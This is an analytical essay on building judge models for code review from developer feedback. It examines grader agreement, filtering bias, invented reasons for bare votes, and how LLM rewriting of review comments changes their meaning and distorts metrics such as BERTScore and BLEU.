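| Llama and GPT-5-nano, rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama and MiniMax-M2.5, rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two graders put the comments in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. So the models agreed only moderately with each other, although Llama agreed almost perfectly with people.

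The share of comments counted as high quality also depended heavily on the cutoff. After removing irrelevant comments, Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted a comment as high quality if it was civil and scored at least 7 for both clarity and conciseness. By this standard, 54% of the comments were high quality. The share would have been 28% with a cutoff of 8 and 95% with a cutoff of 6.

These findings don't contradict each other, and the formula for kappa with credit for near misses helps to show why:

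$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared disagreement}}{\text{average squared disagreement expected by chance}}$$

If two graders have the same average score and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the denominator is $2\sigma^2$. If they differ by one point on a quarter of the comments and agree on the rest, their average squared disagreement is 0.25. In a sample with both terrible and excellent comments, $\sigma$ might be 2, and $\kappa_w$ would be 1 − 0.25/8, or 0.97. In a sample where nearly all comments are decent, $\sigma$ might be 0.5, and $\kappa_w$ would be 1 − 0.25/0.5, or 0.50, even though the graders disagree by the same amount. Rank correlations also fall when scores are close together, because a one-point difference then moves a comment past many others. The set for comparing models was curated, so its scores may have been closer together than those of the 100 comments.

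A cutoff has the same weakness. About 40% of the comments had a 6 as the lower of their two scores, and another 27% had a 7. A one-point disagreement hardly affects $\kappa_w$, but it can decide whether most of these comments are kept. If a second grader ranked the comments exactly as Llama does but always scored them one point lower, their rank correlation would be perfect, yet with a cutoff of 7 Llama would keep 54% of the comments and the other grader 28%.

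Llama's grades may also be closer to those of the two researchers than to those of the other models. The researchers had designed the criteria and refined the prompt until the results looked right to them. The comparison among models included no human scores, so it can't show which model graded best.

A high kappa is therefore not enough for a team that filters feedback. The quality of the training set depends on the comments just above and just below the cutoff, and the team can read a few dozen of each. This check matters even more on a scale from 0 to 5, where one point is a bigger step.

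### Judging feedback by how people responded

A team can also judge a remark by what happened after someone wrote it instead of by its wording. An early example is Shepherd, a model that researchers at Meta trained in 2023 to critique other models' answers. Some of its training data came from discussions on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and the researchers used other users' votes to help pick out good critiques.

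Votes bring in the opinions of many readers, some of whom may know that a claim is false. They also favor popular or early remarks. A more basic problem for developer feedback is that usually only one developer sees a review issue and nobody votes on the reply.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models*, used a different kind of response. They call a review comment desired if it led to a related fix in the code. To detect this automatically, they measured how well a language model could predict the later fix with and without the comment. The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict:

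$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A comment's score is the perplexity of the fix given only the original code, minus its perplexity given both the code and the comment. If the comment lowers the perplexity from 1.3 to 1.2, the typical probability of each token in the fix rises from 77% to 83%, and the score is 0.1. Any comment that scores above zero counts as desired. Yu and colleagues took each comment's median score across four models and classed 43% of the comments in CodeReviewer's training data as desired.

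On 600 comments that two students had labeled by hand, this method was right 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time when shown the comment and the code before and after the fix. Checking only whether the code had changed was right 58.3% of the time. The labels are less certain than these figures make them seem. Yu and colleagues cite a chi-squared test with a high p-value as evidence that the students agreed, but that test can't show that two people gave the same labels to the same comments.

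The larger problem is that a fix shows only that a comment persuaded the code's author. In one example, a reviewer sensibly suggests a different check for an empty name so that it also covers null. The author didn't make the change, so the comment counts as undesired. A mistaken comment from a senior colleague might well lead to a fix and count as desired.

For developer feedback, such a test would work only for thumbs-up votes. If a developer votes thumbs up and then changes the code as the review issue suggested, the approval was probably sincere. After a thumbs down, the code usually stays the same whether or not the developer was right to reject the issue.

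*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) instead uses the reviewer's record as a signal of comment quality, on the grounds that people who have written and reviewed more code give better comments. This signal is easy to compute and might help with correctness, which graders of text mostly ignore. But experienced developers can also write unhelpful comments, such as "no".

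### What a filter does to the mix of opinions

Every filter changes which opinions the judge learns from, even if it makes no mistakes. Let $p_i$ be the share of the feedback that expresses opinion $i$, and $k_i$ the share of that feedback which the filter keeps. The opinion's share of the training set is then

$$q_i = \frac{p_i k_i}{\sum_j p_j k_j}.$$

Suppose 1,000 developers react to review issues, 600 with a thumbs up and 400 with a thumbs down. Satisfied developers rarely explain why, so a filter that requires specific reasons might keep 10% of the positive feedback and 50% of the negative. That leaves 60 positive and 200 negative examples. The positive share has fallen from 60% to 23%, and a judge trained on this set could learn to rate most review issues as bad.

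The same thing happens among the complaints. A developer who thinks an issue is false can often explain why in a few words, such as "line 12 handles it", while one who thinks it is trivial may write only "who cares". If the two complaints are equally common and the filter keeps 80% of the first and 20% of the second, false issues make up four fifths of the negative examples, and the judge gets much less training in spotting trivial ones. This could hurt a system like Meta's, where a typical complaint from beta testers was that the model was too picky about incomplete documentation.

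In the data of Ben Sghaier and colleagues, uncivil comments had an average relevance score of 5.6, against 8.3 for civil ones. The uncivil comments may have been less relevant, or the model may have scored them lower because of their tone. The relevance filter removed the comment "This is gross", which made sense for their purpose because nobody would want a code review model to write that. As a reaction to a review issue, however, the same words would express a strong and clear opinion.

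A team can detect such shifts by comparing the feedback before and after filtering, for example by share of positive votes and type of issue. It can then lower the cutoff for groups that have shrunk, or give their examples more weight. But weighting can't restore an opinion that the filter removed entirely, and it assumes that the few satisfied developers who gave reasons are representative of the many who only clicked thumbs up.

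## Empty feedback and invented critiques

A developer who clicks thumbs down without commenting usually has a reason, but the training data doesn't include it. This is a missing-data problem, and the harm depends on why the reasons are missing. If developers omit them at random, a team can discard the votes without comments and lose only some examples. If developers omit some reasons more often than others, the written reasons misrepresent what developers think, and a model that fills the gaps with similar reasons repeats the bias.

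### How often developers respond

Most review issues get no reaction. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, a study of unsupported claims in review issues at the software company Atlassian, cite earlier research in which developers gave explicit feedback on only about 5% of comments. They collected 2,000 issues that Atlassian's review tool had produced over three months, and 557 of them (28%) had a vote. They call their data consistent with the earlier research, but 28% is much higher than 5%.

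The explanation may be how they chose the 2,000. The tool produces more than 40,000 comments a month, so they took less than 2% of the output, and they don't describe the selection. If it favored issues with votes, the 28% doesn't show how often developers vote. Atlassian's developers may also vote more than most. A team planning to collect feedback would be safer to expect a rate near 5%.

Of the 557 votes, 370 (66%) were thumbs up. Wong and colleagues report a similar weekly share, about 60%, for Meta's released system, but do not say how many issues received a vote.

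Written reactions are also scarce. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a widely used code review tool, in 239 open-source projects. Developers replied to 31,073 of its 332,693 review issues, or 9%. The rate elsewhere is probably lower, because the study included only projects where people had addressed the tool by name in more than 20 code changes. GPT-5.1 classified 36% of the replies as accepting the issue, 56% as rejecting it and 7% as starting a discussion among colleagues.

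### Who stays silent

The votes at Atlassian were mostly positive, while the written replies to CodeRabbit were mostly negative. Differences between the tools and the developers could explain some of the gap, and the labeling prompt could explain more of it. The prompt instructed GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed, planned to act or called in a colleague, so even a neutral question to the tool counted as a rejection.

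Still, some of the difference is probably because satisfied developers have little to explain, while those who disagree may hope explaining will stop the tool from raising the issue again.

The kind of objection matters too, since false issues are easier to argue against than trivial ones. Suppose that half of all thumbs-down votes are for false issues and half for trivial ones, and that developers explain 40% of the former and 10% of the latter. Then 80% of the written reasons are about false issues. Among the silent votes, the share is

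$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4.$$

In this made-up example, a rewriter that assigned the most common written reason to everyone who voted without comment would be wrong for 60% of them. A team could learn the real rates only by asking some of those voters.

### Four things to do with a bare vote

The simplest policy is to drop empty feedback. Every remaining critique is then based on a reason a developer gave, but the training set shrinks, perhaps drastically, and overrepresents developers who tend to explain their judgments.

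A team can instead keep the vote and leave the reason blank. Supervised fine-tuning does not require every target to contain a reason, so the target for a bare thumbs down can be just "invalid". This preserves the balance of positive and negative votes and adds nothing false. But the judge learns little from each such example, and it may start omitting reasons when it should give them, unless the prompt specifies which kind of answer to produce. The team can also set bare votes aside for testing, where a missing reason matters less.

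Asking the developer again is the only policy that recovers the actual reason. It interrupts developers, many won't answer, and those who answer a week later may no longer remember. A short menu of reasons would make answering easier. Lin and colleagues sorted rejections into five reasons, and at the frequencies they found, one click would carry about 2 bits of information, at least twice as much as the vote itself. Even a small random sample of silent voters would show whether their reasons differ from the written ones, provided that most of the sample answers, so the team doesn't need to ask everyone.

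The last policy, used in Meta's prompt, is to have the model write a reason that fits the vote. This costs little, doesn't require asking developers for their reasons, and gives every example a complete critique. But the invented reason may be wrong, and it will look exactly like one a developer gave.

### When an invented reason would be right

The case for inventing a reason depends on three premises. The vote is right, the code shows why it is right, and the model can find what the code shows. If all three hold, the model can write roughly what the developer would have written. The chance of that is a product:

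$$P(\text{right reason}) = P(\text{vote right}) \times P(\text{code shows reason}) \times P(\text{model finds it}),$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. (The model could also hit on the reason by luck, which the formula ignores.) Even fairly good odds on each multiply to something mediocre. At 80% each, the product is 51%.

Developers' votes are often right, but not reliably. Wong and colleagues themselves call the votes noisy. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues note that a developer may click thumbs up out of politeness, or thumbs down out of personal preference. A preference is still useful for training a judge to imitate developers, but a polite or accidental click isn't. When the vote is wrong, a model that must write a reason to fit it will justify a mistake. For example, it will turn an accidental thumbs up on a false warning into a critique saying that the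 warning correctly identifies a bug.

**Does the code show the reason?** Sometimes the evidence is in the same line. In one case from Atlassian, a review model suggested a method that exists only for a special wrapper type, `Optional`. The diff called `.length()` on the value, which works on plain text but not on an `Optional`, so a careful reader could see that the suggestion was wrong. The rejections of CodeRabbit's issues are less encouraging:

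| Why the developer rejected the issue | Share of rejections | Example of a reason | Where the reason is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is false | 43% | The server decides whether there is a next page, so the loop can't run forever | The server's code |
| The flaw is deliberate | 24% | The code is a prototype and doesn't need error handling yet | The developer's plans |
| The developer prefers the code as it is | 18% | The repetitive version is readable enough | The developer's taste |
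| The issue is out of scope | 10% | The change only reworks how the page shows a budget's name | The description of the change |
| Someone has already dealt with it | 5% | A ticket for the outdated library exists | The ticket system |

The diff alone would not have been enough in any of these five examples. Lin and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, but it must be common among the last four kinds, which make up 57% of the rejections. A rewriter that always labeled the issue false would be wrong more than half the time.

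Meta's rewriter gets even less context than its collector. The collector's prompt has fields for the title and summary of the change, which would help identify out-of-scope issues, but the rewriter's prompt has neither.

This problem may grow as review models improve. Over the two years of CodeRabbit data, the share of rejections for issues that were false, redundant or out of scope fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share for deliberate flaws and preferences rose by about the same amount. When a tool makes fewer factual mistakes, developers' remaining objections are harder to see in the code.

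The Atlassian votes support the same conclusion. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues had Gemini 3 check whether the diff supported each issue's claims. With their simplest prompt, 69% of the issues that passed had a thumbs up, which they describe as good alignment with developers' preferences, but so did 66% of all rated issues. Their figures imply that Gemini found unsupported claims in about 42% of the issues developers voted down and about 35% of those they voted up. Gemini's errors account for some of this, and the check ignored whether an issue was worth raising. Even so, a rewriter that looked for an unsupported claim to explain a thumbs down would often find none, and any it found might not be what bothered the developer.

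Wong and colleagues tested the original Llama model, which they also used as the rewriter, on 100 reviews with a thumbs up and 100 with a thumbs down. It matched the vote 56% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. If the model recognized the correct vote in a share $k$ of the cases and guessed the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.56$, so $k$ is 12%. The rewriter has an easier job because it sees the vote. But a model that barely beats chance at predicting which reviews developers will reject probably can't explain the rejections well.

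### One thumbs down, many reasons

The false memory leak warning that Wong and colleagues describe shows what can go wrong. It concerned this line of C++:

```
buffers = new(buffer.data()) EndToEndBuffers
```

The address in parentheses makes this a placement new, which builds the object at that address without allocating memory. The review model treated it as an ordinary allocation and generated a question about whether a smart pointer, which frees memory automatically, would prevent a leak.

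Suppose the developer votes thumbs down and leaves the text box empty. Any of these could be the reason:

- The line allocates nothing, so the warning is false.
- The suggested fix would cause a bug, because an ordinary smart pointer would try to free memory that this line never reserved.
- The developer also thinks the line allocates memory, but the program runs for a few seconds and exits, so a leak wouldn't matter.
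- The team avoids smart pointers in this part of the code.
- The developer only moved the line, and the change is about something else.
- The tool has raised the same point three times this week.

The wording could also be at fault. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a small survey at the telecom company in which expert developers complained that some model-written reviews were incorrect, irrelevant or too verbose.

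A rewriter that recognizes placement new will probably write that the line allocates nothing, which is true whatever the developer's reason for rejecting the warning. A rewriter that makes the same mistake as the review model will treat the warning as correct and have to explain why the developer rejected it. It might write, "The issue is too minor to raise, because the buffers last as long as the program." This fits the vote and sounds like something an experienced engineer would write, but it wrongly implies that there is a leak. A judge trained on it learns that leak warnings are true but unimportant, and may then give a low score to a warning about a real leak.

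Meta's pipeline is exposed to this because its collector and rewriter both began as the same Llama model, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge. The thumbs down might prompt the rewriter to recheck and detect the parentheses, but this isn't guaranteed.

A strong model of late 2026 would very likely recognize placement new. Better models make the third premise much safer, but they have no more access than Llama did to a developer's plans or last week's irritation. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the judge. If the judge is meant to be right about code, a true critique is useful even if the developer had a different reason, though the knowledge then comes from the rewriter and the developer contributes only the vote. If the judge is meant to learn what developers at this company care about, a true critique that gives a reason the developer didn't have teaches it the wrong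 thing.

### Explaining an answer that the model has already seen

Training a model on explanations of known answers has worked before. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model answer questions with its reasoning written out, and kept the reasoning whenever the answer was correct. For each question it got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write new reasoning that led to it, a step they call rationalization. They removed this hint before training, so the examples read as if the model had reached the answer unaided. Meta's pipeline has the same structure, because the rewriter sees the vote but the judge has to learn to produce the critique without it.

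Adding rationalization raised a 6-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge to 72.5%, compared with 68.8% after training on only its own successful reasoning and 60.0% after training on answers alone. On school mathematics, rationalization raised the score only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues added the step because a model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. The same argument applies to bare votes, because a judge has most to learn from the votes that the rewriter would not have predicted.

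But the everyday-knowledge questions had five options each, and a vote has two. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, and they call filtering these out an open problem. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model writes its reasoning before it has seen the answer, knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and guesses the rest with a chance $g$ of being right. Among the answers that pass the filter, the share of lucky guesses is

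$$\frac{(1-k)\,g}{k + (1-k)\,g}.$$

If a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random, lucky guesses make up 17% of the answers that pass the filter when there are five options and 33% when there are two. Llama is estimated to know only 12% of the answers on developers' votes, which have two options, so 79% of its answers that pass would be lucky guesses.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes this kind of filter, without the hint, for training judge models. A team could apply it to bare votes by having the rewriter critique the issue before it sees the vote, and keeping the critique only if it agrees with the vote. Agreement is at least weak evidence that the code supports the vote. The drawback, which also led to rationalization, is that the filter discards every vote that disagrees with the rewriter's critique. If the rewriter sees the vote first, the filter removes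 almost nothing, because a model told to explain a thumbs down will nearly always produce a critique that supports it.

Human readers may not catch the bad reasons either. Zelikman and colleagues showed 20 people explanations of correct answers and asked which justified the answer best. The participants were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not that the model reasoned as well as a human. A reviewer who spot-checks critiques for how convincing they sound might therefore approve the invented ones more readily than the real ones.

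### Right verdicts with flawed reasons

Two later studies measured how often a correct verdict comes with a bad explanation. Wang and colleagues, who found an overall rate of 20–30%, also report rates for individual models. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so some of these critiques may have made a different but valid point. Matching the human critique is still close to the right test for invented critiques, because they are meant to recover a particular person's reason.

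In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, Wang and colleagues found that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

A second model can't easily filter out the unsound critiques. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of deciding whether a critique was sound on 49 examples. When the models judged the critique directly, accuracy was 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% for GPT-5 mini. Comparing its main points with those of a human critique raised accuracy to 92% and 86%. But this method needs a human critique, and a vote without a comment doesn't provide one.

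The most favorable figures come from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, who train models to check solutions to mathematics problems. They gave a small model a problem, a correct solution and a candidate solution. It had to analyze the candidate step by step without mentioning the correct solution, and end with "True" or "False". They kept only the critiques with the right verdict. To check the quality of what was left, they drew 30 critiques from each of two synthetic datasets and had both people and another model assess them:

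| Dataset | Sound according to people | Sound according to DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| For training the 1.5-billion-parameter checker | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| For training the 7-billion-parameter checker | 76.7% | 80.0% |

So roughly a fifth of the critiques were unsound even though every verdict was right. With samples of 30, the true share of sound critiques could be from about 60% to 90%. The one example critique that Yang and colleagues print rejects a wrong answer and gives the correct one, 56, but its first step confuses a graph with its complement, which connects only the pairs of points that the original graph leaves unconnected.

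The model that wrote these critiques had an advantage over Meta's rewriter because it was given a correct solution, while the rewriter has only one click. But the model had only 7 billion parameters, and a current one would make fewer mistakes of this kind. Despite their flaws, the critiques were useful. Yang and colleagues used them to prepare the checkers for further training, and the finished checkers picked correct solutions more often than a simple majority vote did.

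### A hundred reactions under each policy

The following example compares the four policies using illustrative numbers. Of 100 developers who react to a review issue, 60 vote thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. Six of those who approve and 14 of those who disapprove write a usable reason, which leaves 80 votes without one. If the team asks these 80 developers for a reason, 20 reply, of whom 12 had voted thumbs up and 8 thumbs down.

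Suppose that 90% of the bare votes are right, that the code shows the reason for half of these, and that the model finds the reason in 80% of the cases where the code shows it. Then 36% of the invented critiques, or about 29 of the 80, give the developer's real reason. The example also assumes that every written reason is good and that the rewriter preserves it.

| Policy | Critiques in the training set | Critiques with the real reason | Votes used | Share of thumbs up |
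|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop bare votes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| Keep only the vote | 20 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| Ask again, drop the rest | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45% |
| Invent a reason | 100 | 49 | 100 | 60% |

If the team invents reasons, it gets the most correct critiques, but it also gets 51 with the wrong reason and can't tell which ones they are. Some of the 51 would still be true statements about the code, which helps a team that cares only about correctness. Most would also have a correct verdict, but the team can get the same verdicts without the wrong reasons by keeping only the vote.

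A perfect model would raise the number of correct invented critiques only from 29 to 36, because it still couldn't find reasons that aren't in the code. Giving the ordinary model more context, such as related files and the description of the change, would help more. If this raised the share of reasons visible to the model from 50% to 80%, 46 of the invented critiques would be correct. The judge would need the same context, or it would train on reasons it can't check.

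The policies can also be combined. A sincere thumbs up usually means that the issue was true, relevant and worth fixing, so there is little to ask about. A thumbs down means that at least one of these conditions failed, but it doesn't show which. The team could keep the 54 bare thumbs up as votes and ask only the 26 people who silently voted thumbs down. If it got the same 8 replies, it would have 28 critiques with real reasons and could still use all 100 votes, while contacting 26 people instead of 80.

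## What rewriting changes

Even when a developer writes a reason, the rewriter can alter it. It may only fix the grammar, or it may add an argument the developer never made, and a reader who sees only the finished critique can't tell which it did.

### Four degrees of model authorship

The wording of a critique and the reasons in it can come from different sources. For the false null warning in the greeting code, the model's share could range from nothing to everything:

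| Degree | Developer's remark | Critique in the training set | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept verbatim | "wrong, the null case is handled on line 12" | The same words | Nothing |
| Reworded | "ugh, again. see 12" | "The issue is wrong, because line 12 already returns when user is null." | The wording, and what line 12 does |
| Elaborated | "ugh, again. see 12" | "The issue is wrong, because line 12 already returns when user is null, and a second check would clutter the method." | Also a second reason |
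| Invented | None | "The issue is wrong, because line 12 already returns when user is null." | The whole reason |

A critique counts as reworded if the developer stated or pointed to every reason in it, and as elaborated if the model added at least one reason. The boundary is sometimes unclear because a remark like "see 12" points to a reason without stating it.

The reworded and invented critiques in the table are identical, so a team can't tell from the critique alone how much of it the rewriter invented. The team needs a record of origin with at least the vote, the exact remark (even if empty), the diff and review issue as the rewriter saw them, the rewriter's unedited output, and the model and prompt versions. Someone can then classify the critique later by comparing it with the remark.

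A fuller record would also give the source of each reason. In the elaborated critique above, the first reason comes from the developer's remark and line 12, and the second comes only from the model. The rewriter could record these sources as it writes, but it might attribute reasons it added to the developer, so people would have to check a sample.

### A large rewriting experiment

Wong and colleagues don't report how much their rewriter changed. The best measurements come from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, to rewrite human review comments rather than developer feedback.

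They built two datasets. For the first, CuREV, they dropped 5,895 irrelevant comments and had Llama rewrite the rest. The prompt asked for civil, clear and concise comments "without changing its core message or intent". For the second, CuREV+, Llama rewrote only the comments it had graded as poor. Each time, the prompt also included ten randomly chosen good comments as models of style.

| | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
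|---|---|---|---|
| Comments rewritten | 0 | 170,718 | 77,824 |
| Comments kept verbatim | 176,613 | 0 | 92,894 |
| Clarity, as reported | 6.89 | 8.96 | 8.95 |
| Conciseness, as reported | 7.71 | 8.05 | 8.53 |
| Code refinement, CodeBLEU | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Code refinement, exact matches | 408 | 445 | 463 |

The original scores for clarity and conciseness are probably swapped. In a separate breakdown, civil comments average 7.75 for clarity and 6.93 for conciseness, and uncivil comments average 4.34 for both. Since 98.77% of the comments are civil, the overall clarity score should be

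$$0.9877 \times 7.75 + 0.0123 \times 4.34 = 7.71,$$

which is the figure printed for conciseness. The same calculation for conciseness gives 6.90, close to the 6.89 printed for clarity. CuREV therefore improved clarity by about 1.25 points, not 2.07, and conciseness by about 1.16, not 0.34. In the first paper on CuREV, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, attribute the small gain in conciseness to the wordiness of language models, but the gain was probably not small.

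Llama also graded its own rewrites against its own idea of a perfect comment. Its rewrites are likely to resemble that ideal, so the higher scores are weak evidence that people would find the rewrites clearer. Ben Sghaier and colleagues leave a study with developers to future work.

The code refinement test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Llama's ratings. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, received a diff, the old file and one version of the review comment, and had to make the requested change. It did this without additional training on the same 20,000 cases for each dataset, and its code was compared with the expected code. CodeBLEU, which measures partial overlap, including in code structure, rose considerably with the rewritten comments. Exact matches rose from 2.0% of cases to 2.3%, or 55 more out of 20,000.

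The rewrites helped, but clearer wording may not be the only reason. Llama has ten times as many parameters as the model that made the changes, and it had access to the diff. If it added a sensible fix to a vague comment, the smaller model would do better even if the reviewer had meant something else. Ben Sghaier and colleagues could test this by also giving the smaller model comments that Llama wrote without access to the reviewer's. If those helped as much, little of the gain would come from the reviewer's comments.

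### Changes that the prompt did not ask for

Rewriting turned many comments into instructions, although the prompt didn't ask for this. Llama labeled 62.6% of the original comments as prescriptive, meaning that they recommend an action, compared with 90.2% of the comments in CuREV. The share labeled purely descriptive fell from 12.8% to 1%.

These percentages may exaggerate the shift. A comment could have several labels, and CuREV's percentages add up to 118%, while the original ones add up to 100%. If the original figures are shares of all labels instead of all comments, the comparable figure for CuREV is 77%. That is still a substantial change for a rewriter told to preserve intent. The request for a "constructive" tone may have caused some of it, since suggesting a fix is an easy way to sound constructive.

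The word "consider" appears about 142,000 times in CuREV, and 126,340 comments, or 74%, begin with it. In CuREV+, only 10,797 comments do. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that Llama uses "consider" as a polite, professional way to start a comment.

The word "consider" hides how strongly the reviewer felt. This matters more for a judge than the repetition, which would do little harm because nobody needs its critiques to be varied. One reviewer wrote "you need to use `list_delete` here", another told a colleague to move some constants to the top of the class, "where they should be", and a third suggested "'type ReactionData' maybe?" All three rewrites begin with "Consider", so a demand, an instruction and a tentative idea now sound equally firm. Meta's judge has to score review issues by importance, and the force of a remark is one of the few clues to how important the developer thought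 the issue was.

### What the model added to three comments

In other pairs that Ben Sghaier and colleagues print, rewriting changed the content. One reviewer asked, "Why was this change made?" In CuREV, the question is about the reasoning behind adding a `WriteTo` call before closing the writer. The model took the call's name and position from the diff, which is useful because the original question means nothing without the code. However, it may have picked the wrong change if the diff contained several. The model also added a sentence commenting on the change, although the reviewer had made no observation about it. CuREV+ kept this comment verbatim because Llama had graded it as good, although it doesn't suggest anything the author could do.

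In the second case, after some swearing about "TS ids", a reviewer asked "-1 or 0 for invalid?" The two datasets contain different answers:

| Version | What the comment recommends | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing, it asks which of two values to use | None |
| CuREV | Return 0 instead of -1 | Consistency with standard conventions for handling errors |
| CuREV+ | Use neither, but a more explicit value or an exception | It would show better whether an item exists |

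The reviewer can't have meant both. Llama answered the question instead of rewording it, and gave a reason for its answer. CuREV's reason is also doubtful, because -1 is a common convention for "not found".

The comment about `ReactionData` has a similar problem. CuREV recommends defining a type with that name, while CuREV+ recommends giving `ReactionData` some other type, with the made-up name `FooType` as an example. So in two of the four printed examples of poor comments, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues picked to illustrate the improvement, the two rewrites give the reviewer's comment different meanings. Four examples are too few to estimate a rate, but a team can easily check for this problem by rewriting the same remark several times and looking for recommendations or reasons that change between versions, since these probably came from the model. The check won't catch a reason that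 the model adds every time.

In the third case, a reviewer saw a new import (a line that makes code from elsewhere available in a file) and asked "why this import is required ?" The rewrite was longer but faithful, calling the need for the import unclear and asking for an explanation. Ben Sghaier and colleagues then trained a model on CuREV and had it comment on the same change. The model recommended removing the import because the code didn't use it.

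They call this comment accurate, but the printed part of the diff contains only import lines, so it can't show whether the rest of the file uses the new import. The reviewer had asked a question, and the trained model stated an answer as fact, possibly because most of its training examples recommended an action.

The same could happen to developer feedback. If a developer responds to a review issue with "why would I need this?", the rewriter may produce "The suggested check is unnecessary." The developer may have meant that, or may have asked because they didn't understand the warning.

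### What a similarity score can show

To check whether the rewrites preserved meaning, Ben Sghaier and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. For an original with token embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and a rewrite with $\hat h_1, \dots, \hat h_n$, it computes

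$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(h_i, \hat h_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(h_i, \hat h_j),$$

and combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. CuREV averaged 0.836 and the rewritten part of CuREV+ averaged 0.896. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that selective rewriting preserves meaning much better.

Both scores are high, but unrelated texts can also score high. Scores computed with RoBERTa-large, the embedding model used here, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the measure's developers. In a forum thread titled *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a user reports a score of 0.875 for "who are you" and "look at the dogs", which is higher than CuREV's average.

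The developers therefore offer a rescaled score. As *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, explains, it subtracts the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences:

$$\hat F = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}.$$

In an example on PyPI's *BERTScore* page, a raw score of 0.9593 is rescaled to 0.7590, so $b$ is about 0.831 for RoBERTa-large. On the rescaled scale, where random pairs score about 0, CuREV scores 0.03 and the rewritten part of CuREV+ scores 0.38.

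This assumes the published scores are raw, which the paper doesn't specify but their small spread makes likely. CuREV's standard deviation is 0.019. If that were a rescaled figure, the raw scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.003, which is too small for comments this diverse.

The rewrites in CuREV's printed examples are plainly related to the originals, so a score of 0.03 doesn't mean that the texts are unrelated. The developers calculated $b$ from ordinary web text, and short comments full of slang and code may score lower. For one-sentence descriptions of code, *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) found a median of 75 out of 100 for unrelated pairs and 84 for matching ones. CuREV's 0.836 shows very little without a fair baseline, which would pair each rewrite with a random other comment from the same dataset.

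The two datasets' scores are also not directly comparable, because the 0.836 is an average over all the comments and the 0.896 covers only the poor ones. The difference could therefore come from the comments as well as from the method. Scoring both methods on the same 77,824 comments would remove this ambiguity. CuREV+ preserves more meaning overall, mainly because it leaves 54% of the comments unchanged.

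Two texts can get a very high BERTScore even when they differ in a way that matters. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, a test of BERTScore on financial text, got 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%. When they compared different kinds of sentences, BERTScore picked the pair with the closer numbers only 48% of the time after certain systematic edits, such as shifting a date or a decimal. A critique that changes "line 12" to "line 21", or "valid" to "invalid", would probably also score high. A faithful rewrite of "ugh, again. see 12" would score lower because it shares few words with the original. A team can use BERTScore to find heavily altered remarks to read, but not to decide which rewrites are faithful.

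### Why the comment generation test favors rewritten data

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Coder to write review comments, once on each dataset. They used the same 20,000 code changes each time, with three quarters for training and the rest for testing. They scored the results with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in a generated comment also appear in a reference comment. The model trained on the original comments scored 7.71, compared with 11.26 for CuREV and 11.05 for CuREV+.

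But the first model's output was compared with the reviewers' original comments, and the CuREV model's with Llama's rewrites of them, which are easier to match because they resemble each other. For example, "consider adding a null check for the user" and "consider adding a test for the parser" are about different problems, but five of the eight words in the first also appear in the second. Blunter versions, such as "what if user is null?" and "needs a test", have no words in common. A model can therefore raise its BLEU score by learning phrases that Llama often uses, without finding any more of the problems that reviewers found.

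Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that CuREV's gains "may be partly inflated by repeated tokens", especially the frequent "consider". That can't be the whole explanation, because CuREV+ scored almost as high and only 6% of its comments begin with the word. Another likely cause is that Llama had the diff while rewriting and used names from it, as with the `WriteTo` call. The trained model gets the same diff, so it can predict those names more easily than a reviewer's "this" or "here".

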